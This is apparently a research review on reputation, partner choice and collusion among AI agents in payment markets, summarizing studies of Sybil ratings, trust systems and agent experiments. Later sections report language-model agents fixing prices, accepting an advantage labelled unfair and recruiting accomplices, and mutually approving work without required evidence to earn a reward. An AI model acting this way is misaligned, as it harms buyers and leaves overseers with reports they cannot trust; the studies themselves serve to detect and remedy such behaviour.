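AI agents already pay and rate each other under systems that let anyone open a new account. When an agent requests something from a server that uses the x402 payment protocol, the server replies with the web's standard "payment required" code and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization, and an intermediary submits the payment to a blockchain, usually in a digital token pegged to the dollar. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 66.1 million such payments from late March to late August 2026, with a median of one cent.

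ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for three public registries, the first of which went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running on the main networks in May. Owners can transfer the identity tokens, so they can also sell an agent's good reputation to someone who plans to exploit it.

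In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry's one safeguard against fake praise is that an agent's owner and operators cannot rate the agent, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
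| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

One fake rating is usually enough to fabricate a reputation, because most agents have only a few ratings and the registry summarizes them with a plain average. Even if no rating could exceed 100, a single perfect score would lift the median agent above 90. The registry actually accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. On Base, a fake rating costs $0.0027. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, which is little to steal but still 259 times the cost of the fake.

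The figures for Sybils are less certain than those for cost. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source, but a platform that sets up wallets for many separate users could produce the same pattern. However, the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like a script than independent clients. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

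The study does not show that fake ratings cost any buyer money. The standard includes a warning against averaging all ratings and leaves better scoring methods to others, so the results are evidence against the raw ratings but not necessarily against every service that might filter them. However, *TruthMarketTwin* (2026) reports agents exploiting weak reputation rules.

Two repairs that Xiong and colleagues recommend would not help much. The first is to use the median rating instead of the average, which would defeat a single extreme rating. But agents on Base had only 4.3 ratings on average, so five fakes, costing about 1.4 cents in total, would outnumber the real ones and set the median. The second is to require every rating to refer to a real payment or task. That would stop reviewers who have never bought anything, but an owner can pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the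 transaction fee.

### Ratings that cost money to fake

Anduin, the system that Ramji and colleagues propose, ignores payments that an attacker could have made to itself. It needs no reviews. A buyer starts from the providers it already pays, looks up who else pays them, and considers what those other customers buy. Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, which issues the token that most x402 payments use and so has an interest in showing that payment records are useful.

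Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a weather service, and another agent has paid $8 each to that service and a map service. From the buyer's point of view, the map service gets a rating of 4, because the rating can be no larger than the smallest payment in the chain of payments linking them. An attacker that wants the same rating for a worthless service must first pay the weather service $4. The payment from its fake customer to its own service costs it only a fee. Ramji and colleagues prove that a rating can never exceed what the attacker has paid to providers it doesn't control, however many identities it creates. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of the providers the buyer already uses.

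The test covered 813 buyers that later paid an established provider for the first time. The best version of Anduin put the provider each buyer chose at the top of its list in 22.8% of cases, and the lists averaged about 380 providers. Ranking providers by how many similar customers they had did about as well, at 23.2%, but was much easier to manipulate. An attacker would have to spend $358 to come first for all 813 buyers under the simple count. Under Anduin, the attacker would have to spend $8,259, a fifth of everything those buyers had spent. Targeted attacks are cheaper. An attacker could spend $291 to come first on the list of the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612.

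Anduin measures who gets paid, which doesn't quite measure who is honest. Under x402, a buyer pays before it sees the file, so a customer that received junk still counts in the seller's favour. About half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, and the record doesn't show whether those buyers were satisfied. Repeat customers are better evidence, and the rating predicted best when it counted the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a provider. An agent's decision to stay with a partner or leave therefore gives others information, and a fake customer has to spread its payments over several days to imitate a returning one.

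Repeat business seems to be scarce in this market. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days that Ramji and colleagues used for their ratings, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. Some of the others may have come back under new addresses, but either way a seller had little reason to expect a particular customer to return. Anduin gives no ratings to a buyer without payment history or to a seller that no similar customer has tried.

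### Limiting what a cheat can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) assumes that some ratings will be wrong and limits the damage they can do. Each agent extends trust, measured in dollars, to agents it has dealt with. It can pay a stranger only if a chain of these links connects them and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment reserves that amount of trust on each link until the buyer reports how the deal went. A good report frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment. A bad report permanently removes the reserved trust.

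If honest agents extend a total of $20 to a group of cheats, they can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at any time. Creating thousands of identities that praise each other doesn't raise this limit, because the money still has to pass through the same links. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, as the design guarantees.

A new seller pays a fee it can't recover for its first link, and a $1 fee gives it $1 of trust. Cheating one customer and returning under a new name gains nothing, since each new name costs as much as the seller can steal with it. A more patient seller can still profit by cheating. After 50 honest sales at $1 each to different buyers, it has up to $51 of trust to exploit at once, like the agents of Gatta and colleagues that abscond once they are trusted. AgentValve caps the amount such a seller can steal but doesn't remove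 the incentive to steal it.

Dishonest buyers are a problem too, because a false complaint destroys trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by limiting the length of the chains. With chains of at most four links, a buyer that has paid honest agents $10 can destroy at most $30 of the trust between them.

The system also relies on a starting set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, so it is not fully decentralized. It is too expensive for most current trade, because admitting a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 and the median x402 payment is one cent.

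### Who should stand behind an identity?

All these defences would be easier if each agent's name could be traced to a person or firm. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the identity that a protocol assigns from the party that bears the consequences, and ERC-8004 provides only the assigned identity. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity as part of the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

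The more a cheat can steal, the more reliably a market must be able to identify its owner. In the running example, a 6% chance of tracing a cheat to its owner is enough to deter cheating on small trades, if the owner is then excluded for good. For a theft worth 10, the chance has to be at least 56%. Above 18, even certain exclusion is not enough, because the owner gains more from the theft than from all of its future trade. Reputation alone therefore can't protect large sums, which need deposits, limits on exposure or an owner that a court can reach.

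Requiring identification also harms honest people. Friedman and Resnick point out that support forums for diseases such as AIDS could not function without anonymity, and that whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people who want to keep their purchases private also depend on it. A company might not want its rivals to see which data its agents are buying. Making every agent show its owner's legal name would expose all these people and companies to deter cheats, most of whom steal only a few cents.

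Certificates that nobody can replace seem to me the best compromise for ordinary trade, because a cheat's next agent only has to inherit its record for deterrence to work, even if nobody knows whose record it is. These certificates give the issuer a lot of power. Enforcement remains decentralized because the issuer doesn't rule on who cheated, but it decides who may enter, and a careless or corrupt issuer could hand out second certificates. Firms are a weak point in any such scheme, since an owner can deliberately found a new company much as it can open a new account, although a company costs more than the fraction of a cent needed for an account.

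An open market could still admit agents without certificates if it made them pay dues or limited them to small trades. Agents that can't or won't identify themselves could then take part, but a cheater that kept returning under new identities would face the same dues or limits each time.

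## When are willing cooperators shut out?

Honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first because others can't tell them from cheats who have returned under new names. An agent that keeps its name can be suspected too, just because it has lost its partner, since many of the other agents looking for a partner are cheats.

### Who is looking for a partner?

Suppose 100 agents play the data swap in pairs. Ten are defectors that always send junk. The other 90 are cooperators that send good records and leave any partner that sends junk. In each round, 5% of cooperative pairs also break up by accident, perhaps because a connection fails. Pairs of defectors separate too, since neither gains by staying. Every agent without a partner gets a random one before the next round.

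All ten defectors are then in the matching pool in every round. Let x be the number of cooperators there. Each meets a defector with probability 10/(x + 10), so 10x/(x + 10) cooperators receive junk and return to the pool. The remaining cooperators are in cooperative pairs, and 5% of them lose their partners. The pool is stable when

x = 10x/(x + 10) + 0.05(90 − 10x/(x + 10)).

This simplifies to x² − 4x − 45 = 0, which gives x = 9. The pool holds ten defectors and nine cooperators, so defectors are 10% of the population but 53% of the agents looking for a partner. The model of Izquierdo and colleagues had a similar imbalance. The imbalance grows when partnerships are more stable. If only 1% of cooperative pairs broke up per round, defectors would make up 74% of the pool.

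About 4.7 of the nine cooperators have just left a defector, and 4.3 have lost a good partner by accident. None has cheated, but a stranger who knows only that they need a partner should think each of them more likely than not to be a defector. A cooperator with a run of bad luck looks even more suspect, because the agents that have needed a new partner four rounds in a row include ten defectors and only 1.5 cooperators. Refusing anyone with that history turns away one cooperator for about every seven defectors, which is sensible for the agent that refuses but may leave the cooperator with nobody to trade with.

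The pool would be much better if pairs of defectors broke up only by accident. It would then hold about 5.8 cooperators and 1.8 defectors, or 24% defectors. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, reach a related conclusion for larger groups. They argue that the best rule for cooperation keeps together only groups whose members all behave alike, including groups of defectors.

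Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) found in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* that cooperators and defectors can coexist in the long run when people can leave a partner who defects.

### How one bad report can shut an agent out

Suppose buyers hire only data sellers with at least 90% good reports. A seller with nine good reports out of ten then receives a false complaint, and its score drops to 82%. It needs nine more good reports to get back to 90%, but no buyer that follows the rule will hire it, so its score stays at 82%. Later buyers may also notice that it has had no recent customers and trust it even less, although the lack of customers is a result of the same false complaint.

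Exclusion can also make a willing cooperator start cheating. An excluded seller that expects no further business loses nothing by cheating the occasional buyer it still gets.

Several things can stop this spiral. Independent evidence, such as a copy of the file that another agent can check, may disprove the false complaint at the start. Trial jobs let the seller earn new reports at little risk to the buyer, but they test competence better than honesty, because a patient cheat will behave well on a small job. Buyers can also forgive a complaint after some time. As shown earlier, excluding a cheat for ten rounds in the running example deters it almost as well as excluding it forever.

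A short memory works the same way, but only if reports expire by date. Counting only the last ten jobs wouldn't help the seller, because it has no new jobs to push the complaint out of its record.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) is a rare test of part of this spiral with AI agents. Each day for 30 days, 50 shippers run by commercial language models chose among 20 freight carriers. Carriers without ratings risked a cold-start trap, in which their lack of ratings kept them from getting the work they needed to earn some. Ezaki and colleagues cite field evidence of such exclusion among human workers.

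Poor early reviews did not shut carriers out here. The most popular carriers filled up and raised their prices, so shippers tried others. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 was rated 0.25 after its first four reviews, but it went on to carry 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

However, this market made second chances unusually easy. A carrier's reliability affected its reviews but not whether the goods arrived, so shippers risked nothing by trying a badly rated one. Carriers also had limited capacity, so when popular ones filled up, shippers turned to their rivals. This overflow does not occur with sellers of data files, who can serve almost any number of customers.

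### Why a victim might keep quiet

A cheat can be excluded everywhere only if its victims report it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that permanent exclusion can discourage victims from reporting, even if nobody ever defects by accident.

The paper's example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, unseen by the third person. People can hide past events but can't invent them. When two people meet, one who puts in effort a loses a² and gives the other a + a². If pairs meet at rate λ and people discount the future at rate r, two people on their own can sustain an effort of λ/r. If everyone automatically learned of any cheating and shunned the cheat forever, all three could sustain twice that effort, because a cheat would lose two relationships instead of one.

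Suppose that Ann cheats Bob, who then meets Carol. If he tells her, both will shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol will then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only λ/r. If he says nothing, Carol will put in the higher effort and Bob can cheat her, which he has less reason to avoid than before because he has already lost Ann. Bob prefers to tell the truth only if the three were putting in no more than λ/r, in which case the threat of exclusion by everyone did not raise their effort.

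Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion has this flaw in groups of any size. Temporary exclusion can do better, because Bob can expect to work with Ann again once she is forgiven. If he cheats Carol, he may still be excluded at that point and miss the chance. In their arrangement, each cheater is forgiven at a separate random time. It fails if everyone is forgiven at once.

The proof for permanent exclusion relies on an extreme case in which everyone except the current partner has cheated the same person. This is very unlikely in a large market, where a victim can also find new partners, so the temptation to keep quiet is probably weaker there than the theorem implies.

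Permanent exclusion works again if partners must register each meeting publicly and can prove what happened at it, because silence about a registered meeting then suggests guilt. Exclusion fails if they can prove only that they met, since the cheat and its victim would both rather claim that the meeting went well. Public payment records for AI agents are closer to this second case, because they show that a buyer paid but not what it received.

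In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2022) find that honest reporting limits the volume of trade if both sides can gain by cheating, but not if only one side can. Victims may therefore report more honestly in a purchase of data, where only the seller can cheat, than in a swap.

### Leave at once, or give a second chance?

Honest agents also make mistakes, so a rule of leaving after the first bad file breaks up good pairs. Studies of partners that can't leave each other favour forgiveness. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that, with noise, an agent that never forgives inevitably ends up defecting every time. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) finds that unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones when players are very patient and mistakes are rare.

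These results don't apply directly when agents can leave their partners. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the option to change partners makes the game less vulnerable to noise, because an agent can escape a partner that never forgives.

How much an agent loses by leaving too readily depends on the pool. In the market of 100 agents, an agent that leaves a good partner meets 1.1 defectors on average before it finds another good one, and loses about 3 in payoff. An agent that stays one more round with a defector loses about 2.8, because it gets −1 instead of the average of 1.84. The table compares this pool with one that has the same share of defectors as the population, assuming that mistakes are too rare to change these averages.

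| | 53% of the pool defects | 10% of the pool defects |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from leaving a good partner | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Loss from keeping a defector for another round | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Leave if the chance that the partner is a defector exceeds | 51% | 10% |

So an agent should be strict when good replacements are easy to find, and more forgiving when they are not.

An agent should also consider how long it has known its partner. If honest agents send a bad file in 5% of rounds, a stranger from the worse pool whose first file is bad has a 96% chance of being a defector, so the agent should leave. If a partner sends a bad file after ten good ones, that partner can't be one of the ten agents that always defect, so the agent should stay.

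If every cooperator follows this mixed rule, cooperators average about 1.75 per round, compared with 1.69 if they all leave after any bad file. The difference is small because strict agents return many good partners to the pool, which lowers the share of defectors there to 35%. The difference would be larger if new partners had to start slowly.

A cheat may behave well for ten rounds and then exploit its partner's patience, so forgiveness needs a limit. Over ten rounds, a strict rule that allows no bad files ends 40% of partnerships with an honest agent that makes mistakes 5% of the time, while a rule that allows one bad file ends only 9%. A calculating partner could deliberately send junk once every ten rounds, twice as often as an honest agent does by accident. This would reduce its partner's payoff by an additional 0.15 per round, a fairly small loss compared with the benefit of keeping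 so many more good partners. No experiment appears to have compared strict and forgiving rules for leaving when partners make mistakes.

### The advantage of answering first

A seller can also lose business when nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, developed at Microsoft, in which agents shop on customers' behalf. Each agent searches for a restaurant or contractor, exchanges messages with the businesses' own agents and accepts an offer.

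The buying agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was smaller in some cases, such as when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Position in the search results had little effect on the most capable models.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Longer lists also led to worse choices. When the number of results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

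When two offers are equally good, a buyer who takes the first one saves time and loses nothing. The habit does harm when a slower seller would have been better. It also concentrates trade, even when no one misbehaves. If the same seller always answers first, even the mildest preference in this experiment gives it 60% of the business. In a market with reviews, that seller would then collect more reviews too. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this feedback, since their agents did not learn from earlier purchases.

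Nobody appears to have repeated the first-offer test with newer models, but related tests have had mixed results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested how 28 models chose between hotels. Five small models took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, weighed the options, although some still leaned towards one position. The hotels appeared side by side, so the test doesn't show whether these models would wait for a second offer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) also found that shopping agents chose the first product shown too often, but many of the models it tested, such as GPT-4o, are older.

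More reasoning can make an agent search more widely without choosing better. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 acted as a seller facing several buyers. It contacted 1.1 buyers on average without reasoning and 3.8 with a high level of reasoning, but it sold to the buyer who valued the product most in 69% of cases without reasoning and only 47% with it. In this version of the test, that buyer usually made the highest opening offer, so following the highest offer worked well.

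Agents that compare all the options can still concentrate trade if they share tastes. On the first day in the freight market, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 shippers, depending on the run. Given the same carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. Neither mixing the three companies' models nor shuffling the list of carriers had a clear effect on concentration. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by about a third. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, where buyers and sellers all ran on GPT-5.1, trade was also much more concentrated than in a comparable experiment with people.

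Sales claims can add to an established seller's lead. Buecheler and colleagues measured how much more a product with a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" could cost before an agent stopped favouring it. For sentences that won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, this premium ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. An honest newcomer can't claim over 1,000 customers, so it may have to charge less for the same product.

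### Deserved and undeserved exclusion

Exclusion is justified if an agent has cheated and would probably do so again, and mistaken if the agent has cooperated and would continue to. An agent may also lose partners because it tries to do good work but can't. Its partners then have as good a reason to leave as if it had cheated, but the threat of leaving can't make it more capable. The agent may be able to keep trading by taking easier jobs or charging less, or its owner can move it to a better model.

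The owner may not realize this is necessary. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded people's belongings for them. People represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse deals than those represented by Claude Opus 4.5, but didn't notice their disadvantage. An owner whose agent gets fewer offers could overlook the problem just as easily, whether the cause is low ability or a false complaint.

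Some exclusion is necessary because the prospect of it keeps other agents honest. In the market of 100 agents, an agent gains 1 by cheating an established partner but loses about 3 if it has to return to the pool. If only 10% of the pool were defectors, the loss would be 0.3, and cheating would be worthwhile. The threat deters cheating only if defectors make up at least 26% of the pool. If defectors stayed with each other, their share would be only 24%, so the arrangement that most helps unlucky cooperators would also remove the deterrent.

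The threat to expel or leave a cheat also has to be credible. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) notes that expelling a member can hurt the rest of the group, which may make them reluctant to do it, but shows that ostracism can still promote cooperation. Credibility is less of a problem when an agent leaves a cheat for a better partner. Being left can deter cheating even if it isn't disastrous. In the model of lasting pairs in *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate*, cooperation was often greatest when separating had a moderate cost.

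AI agents may also exclude too few cheats. In one version of the GPT-5.1 market, buyers could recognize sellers who had cheated before but still chose by price. Each group of buyers earned $55 on average over 16 rounds, but would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

The need for a penalty doesn't justify imposing it on agents that lost their partners by accident. The reference letters described earlier could spare many of them. Of the nine cooperators in the pool, 4.3 had just lost a good partner and would have a letter. The other 4.7 had just left a defector and would get no letter from it, so they would need other evidence that they hadn't cheated, such as a checkable copy of the bad file.

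## When do agents form closed groups or collude?

Partner choice gives agents a reason to treat their partners well, even when the partnership harms others. The condition for cooperation, δ(S − N) ≥ c, compares what an agent gains by cheating its partner with what it loses if the partner leaves. It has no term for anyone outside the partnership, so two sellers who agree to overcharge their customers can satisfy it as easily as two agents who swap good records.

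Collusion here means cooperation among some agents at the expense of others, or in breach of rules they were meant to follow. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as secretive cooperation that harms another party. The broader definition suits AI agents better, because sellers can keep prices high together without secrecy or even conversation.

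### Two sellers and ten buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same file of shipping prices to ten buyers in each round. Supplying a file costs the seller 1. Six of the buyers would pay up to 4 for it, and the other four would pay up to 2. If the sellers compete, the price falls to about 1, so the sellers earn nothing and the buyers together gain 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 22. If both sellers charge 4, four buyers drop out, the sellers earn 9 each, or 18 in total, and the buyers lose their entire gain of 22.

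A seller that charges slightly less than 4 can take all six remaining customers and earn almost 18 instead of 9. Suppose its rival responds by charging 1 forever. With δ = 0.9, keeping the price at 4 is worth 9/0.1 = 90 and undercutting is worth almost 18, so neither seller gains by undercutting. If n sellers share the customers equally, they can keep the price at 4 when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which allows up to ten sellers at δ = 0.9.

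Only the threat of a price war deters undercutting here, and a price war is partner control. Leaving would be a weak threat because a seller that undercuts its partner gains the partner's customers. In the data swap, by contrast, an agent that cheats and loses its partner has nobody to trade with until it finds another. If the rival seller ended their understanding but went on charging 4, the undercutter would earn almost 18 in every round. Partner choice can hold a cartel together only if the members also need something from one another, such as data or referrals, that they lose when the others drop them.

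The buyers can at least refuse to buy. But if two agents swap records that include a company's confidential shipments, the company has no partner to leave, because it isn't a party to the swap.

### Favouring one's own group

A group can become closed without anyone planning it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave and received. Each agent then made one-off decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Favouritism is the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

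The group name alone produced favouritism of about 2 points. After agents watched groups favour their own members for ten rounds, favouritism rose by about another 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents also favoured strangers who had their group's name.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points evenly between the two groups after live play. Astra and Sonnet seem to have done this because they started out even-handed and so never saw any favouritism. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points and Sonnet by 5.7, but Opus by only 0.8. After a history in which their own group had favoured the other one, all 18 models favoured the other group too. The agents mostly copied what they had watched their group do, so a population of even-handed agents may not stay even-handed once a few biased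 ones join.

How an individual has behaved can matter more to an agent than which group that individual belongs to. In one scripted history, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and a member of the other group had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, but the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. Partner choice based on conduct therefore needs agents that can keep track of individuals. Some mid-sized models, such as GPT-4.1, went back to slightly favouring the insider when the decision displayed the group names.

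Agents left groups that mistreated them. When two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds and the rest went along, 92% to 100% of agents on 14 of the 15 models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. On 13 models, no agent gave up points to leave when it had not been mistreated. When another group mistreated them, many agents gave up points to move to a neutral third group, including on models whose agents had said they would stay.

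Invitations had more effect on whether agents changed groups than the freedom to leave did. As mentioned earlier, a standing invitation drew away 24% to 80% of agents that nobody had mistreated. In a separate test with rich and poor groups, agents could change groups for free, but at most 10% did so on 14 of the 15 models. When a richer group then invited them, 93% of agents on GPT-4o moved, but at most 3% did on GPT-5.4, o3 and four other models, and at most 2% on the Claude models.

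Agents didn't punish deserters, but on 11 models they gave a newcomer about 1 point and an established member about 9. This gap could lock agents into their groups, as a trust-building phase does, because an agent that leaves has to start as a newcomer elsewhere. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't measure how long newcomers take to catch up.

Evidence on whether agents prefer partners like themselves is mixed. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, agents with an assigned personality chose similar partners less often than chance would predict. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites Papachristou and Yuan (2025), who found that language models forming networks preferred links to similar models.

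### Choosing an accomplice

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) comes closest to directly testing partner choice in collusion. The experiment offered one of four competing agents a private advantage, which the prompt described as unfair to the others. If the agent accepted, it picked a partner, and the alliance took effect only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted the offer at least 98% of the time.

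Alliances often failed to form because agents invited a partner that refused. For one kind of advantage, GPT-4.1 picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 picked Claude in 95%. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempted alliances and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's formed. But when a neutral description replaced the word "unfair", Claude accepted the same offer 49% of the time and an offer of another kind of advantage every time.

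In this experiment, an agent that was refused could not ask another. If it had been able to, it would probably have found a willing partner, because the other models in the group rarely refused. Freedom to search for partners helps honest agents get away from cheats, but here it would help an agent get around the one that refused.

### High prices without an agreement

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language-model agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents, which ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, were prompted to maximize profit and to value the next round at 95% of the current one. They could see their rivals' past prices but couldn't talk to each other.

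Two such agents settled at $1.80 on average, when a competitive price would have been $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged $1.92. Keppo and colleagues compare all their prices with $1.47. That understates collusion among larger numbers of sellers, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. For four sellers, Lee puts it at $1.33 in the same market. The last column below makes the correction, using the market's demand formula:

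| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

With five sellers, prices never settled in 1,000 rounds, and the table gives the lowest price in the final round. So a fifth seller weakened collusion a lot but didn't clearly restore competition. With three sellers, the agents charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge, although they might have picked that price because it's a round number.

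Five sellers probably failed because they did not coordinate, and their written reasoning was full of worry about being undercut. It is unlikely that undercutting had become too tempting. By the same formula, the threat of permanent competition can sustain the monopoly price among five sellers if they value the next round at 62% or more of the current one, and the prompt set this value at 95%.

Differences between two sellers also lowered prices. When the prompt told one seller to care only about the current round, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, they were 7% above it. A language model and a Q-learner never settled on a price, and their prices stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, with prices 21% above the competitive level.

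Collusion is less fragile among newer agents. Two similar GPT-5-mini sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, and sellers still charged 36% above it when they differed in patience and 42% when they differed in information. Instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion brought its prices below the competitive level. However, Lee reports that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in the experiments of *Institutional AI* (2026), where sellers chose quantities instead of prices.

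Lee's own experiment tested cheap models from four companies in markets of four sellers. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92%, more than four sellers of either kind, while markets with one seller from each company averaged 2%.

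In the mixed markets, sellers that kept prices high earned less than those that followed just below them. Gemini sellers opened and settled at the highest prices. Once prices had settled, they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about a fifth of the time. DeepSeek sellers priced a little lower and made more money. A firm that compared these earnings might stop keeping its prices high, but these agents never made the comparison.

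### Does anyone punish undercutting?

In cartel theory, prices stay high because members expect to be punished for cutting them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and comparing its rival's prices in the two markets. A rival that maximizes its current profit will also lower its price somewhat, so they counted a reaction as punishment only if it exceeded that response.

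Of nine agents that had instructions but no special training, only the one running on GPT-5.2 punished its rival for cutting prices. When the rival cut its price by 10%, this agent matched the full cut, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have cut by about a third as much. Yet its prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. Several other agents charged high prices without reacting to their rival. Many agents wrote about price wars, but this did not predict how they behaved.

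Tran and Yu also trained a small model by reinforcement learning. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its own price high. Two copies of the trained model earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither reacted when the other cut its price, so a 10% cut was profitable. When the same model trained against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this version earned the same high profits, and in four of nine training runs a 10% cut lost money, although cuts of up to 5% were still profitable in those runs.

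Nobody could tell these pairs apart from their prices alone, but they would respond differently to a newcomer. A seller that undercuts the first pair can keep its gains, while one that undercuts the second soon faces lower prices. The distinction also affects the remedy. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes to break collusion by removing the threat of punishment behind it. That should work on Q-learners, which punish in this market, but it can't do much about sellers that keep prices high without such a threat. Tran and Yu didn't test the agents of Keppo and colleagues, so it's unclear which kind those were.

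### Replacing a colluder

An operator who discovers collusion might replace one of the agents. This tends to work for Q-learners, because each has adapted to a particular rival. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with language models. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy in practice, and a reward favoured approving the work anyway. A pair colluded when both agents approved work without the evidence the rule required. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs once they had begun to collude, then resumed each pair under different conditions.

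After a notice that the reward had stopped, pairs still colluded in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

When the reward had stopped and a new agent replaced one of the colluding partners, the new agent never colluded. The remaining colluder still broke the rule in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it broke the rule less often than when paired with its old partner, so an honest newcomer had some influence.

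Collusion usually came back if the reward was still in place. When the remaining colluder was paired with a newcomer running on a different model, collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Two fresh agents with the same mix of models began to collude in 38 of 90 runs, so the reward alone accounts for much of the renewed collusion, and the remaining colluder accounts for the rest.

The agents' memory kept them colluding after the reward stopped. Wiping both agents' memories at that point ended collusion in every pair, but deleting only one part, such as past messages or private notes, usually didn't. Partner choice also depends on memory, because an agent needs it to recognize partners that have cheated it. If an operator wipes that memory to stop collusion, the agent has to learn again which partners cheated.

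Removing the cause of the collusion was the most reliable remedy. Once the agents could exchange the full evidence, they were able to follow the rule, and former colluders approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Cahyono knew the cause, having built it into the game, but operators will often have to look for it.

The experimenter, not the agents, decided who was replaced. If the colluder could have dismissed a partner that refused to collude, it might have escaped the newcomer's influence. It could also have kept searching for a partner that gave in sooner, while the reward lasted. Nobody appears to have tested this.

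### When exit breaks collusion

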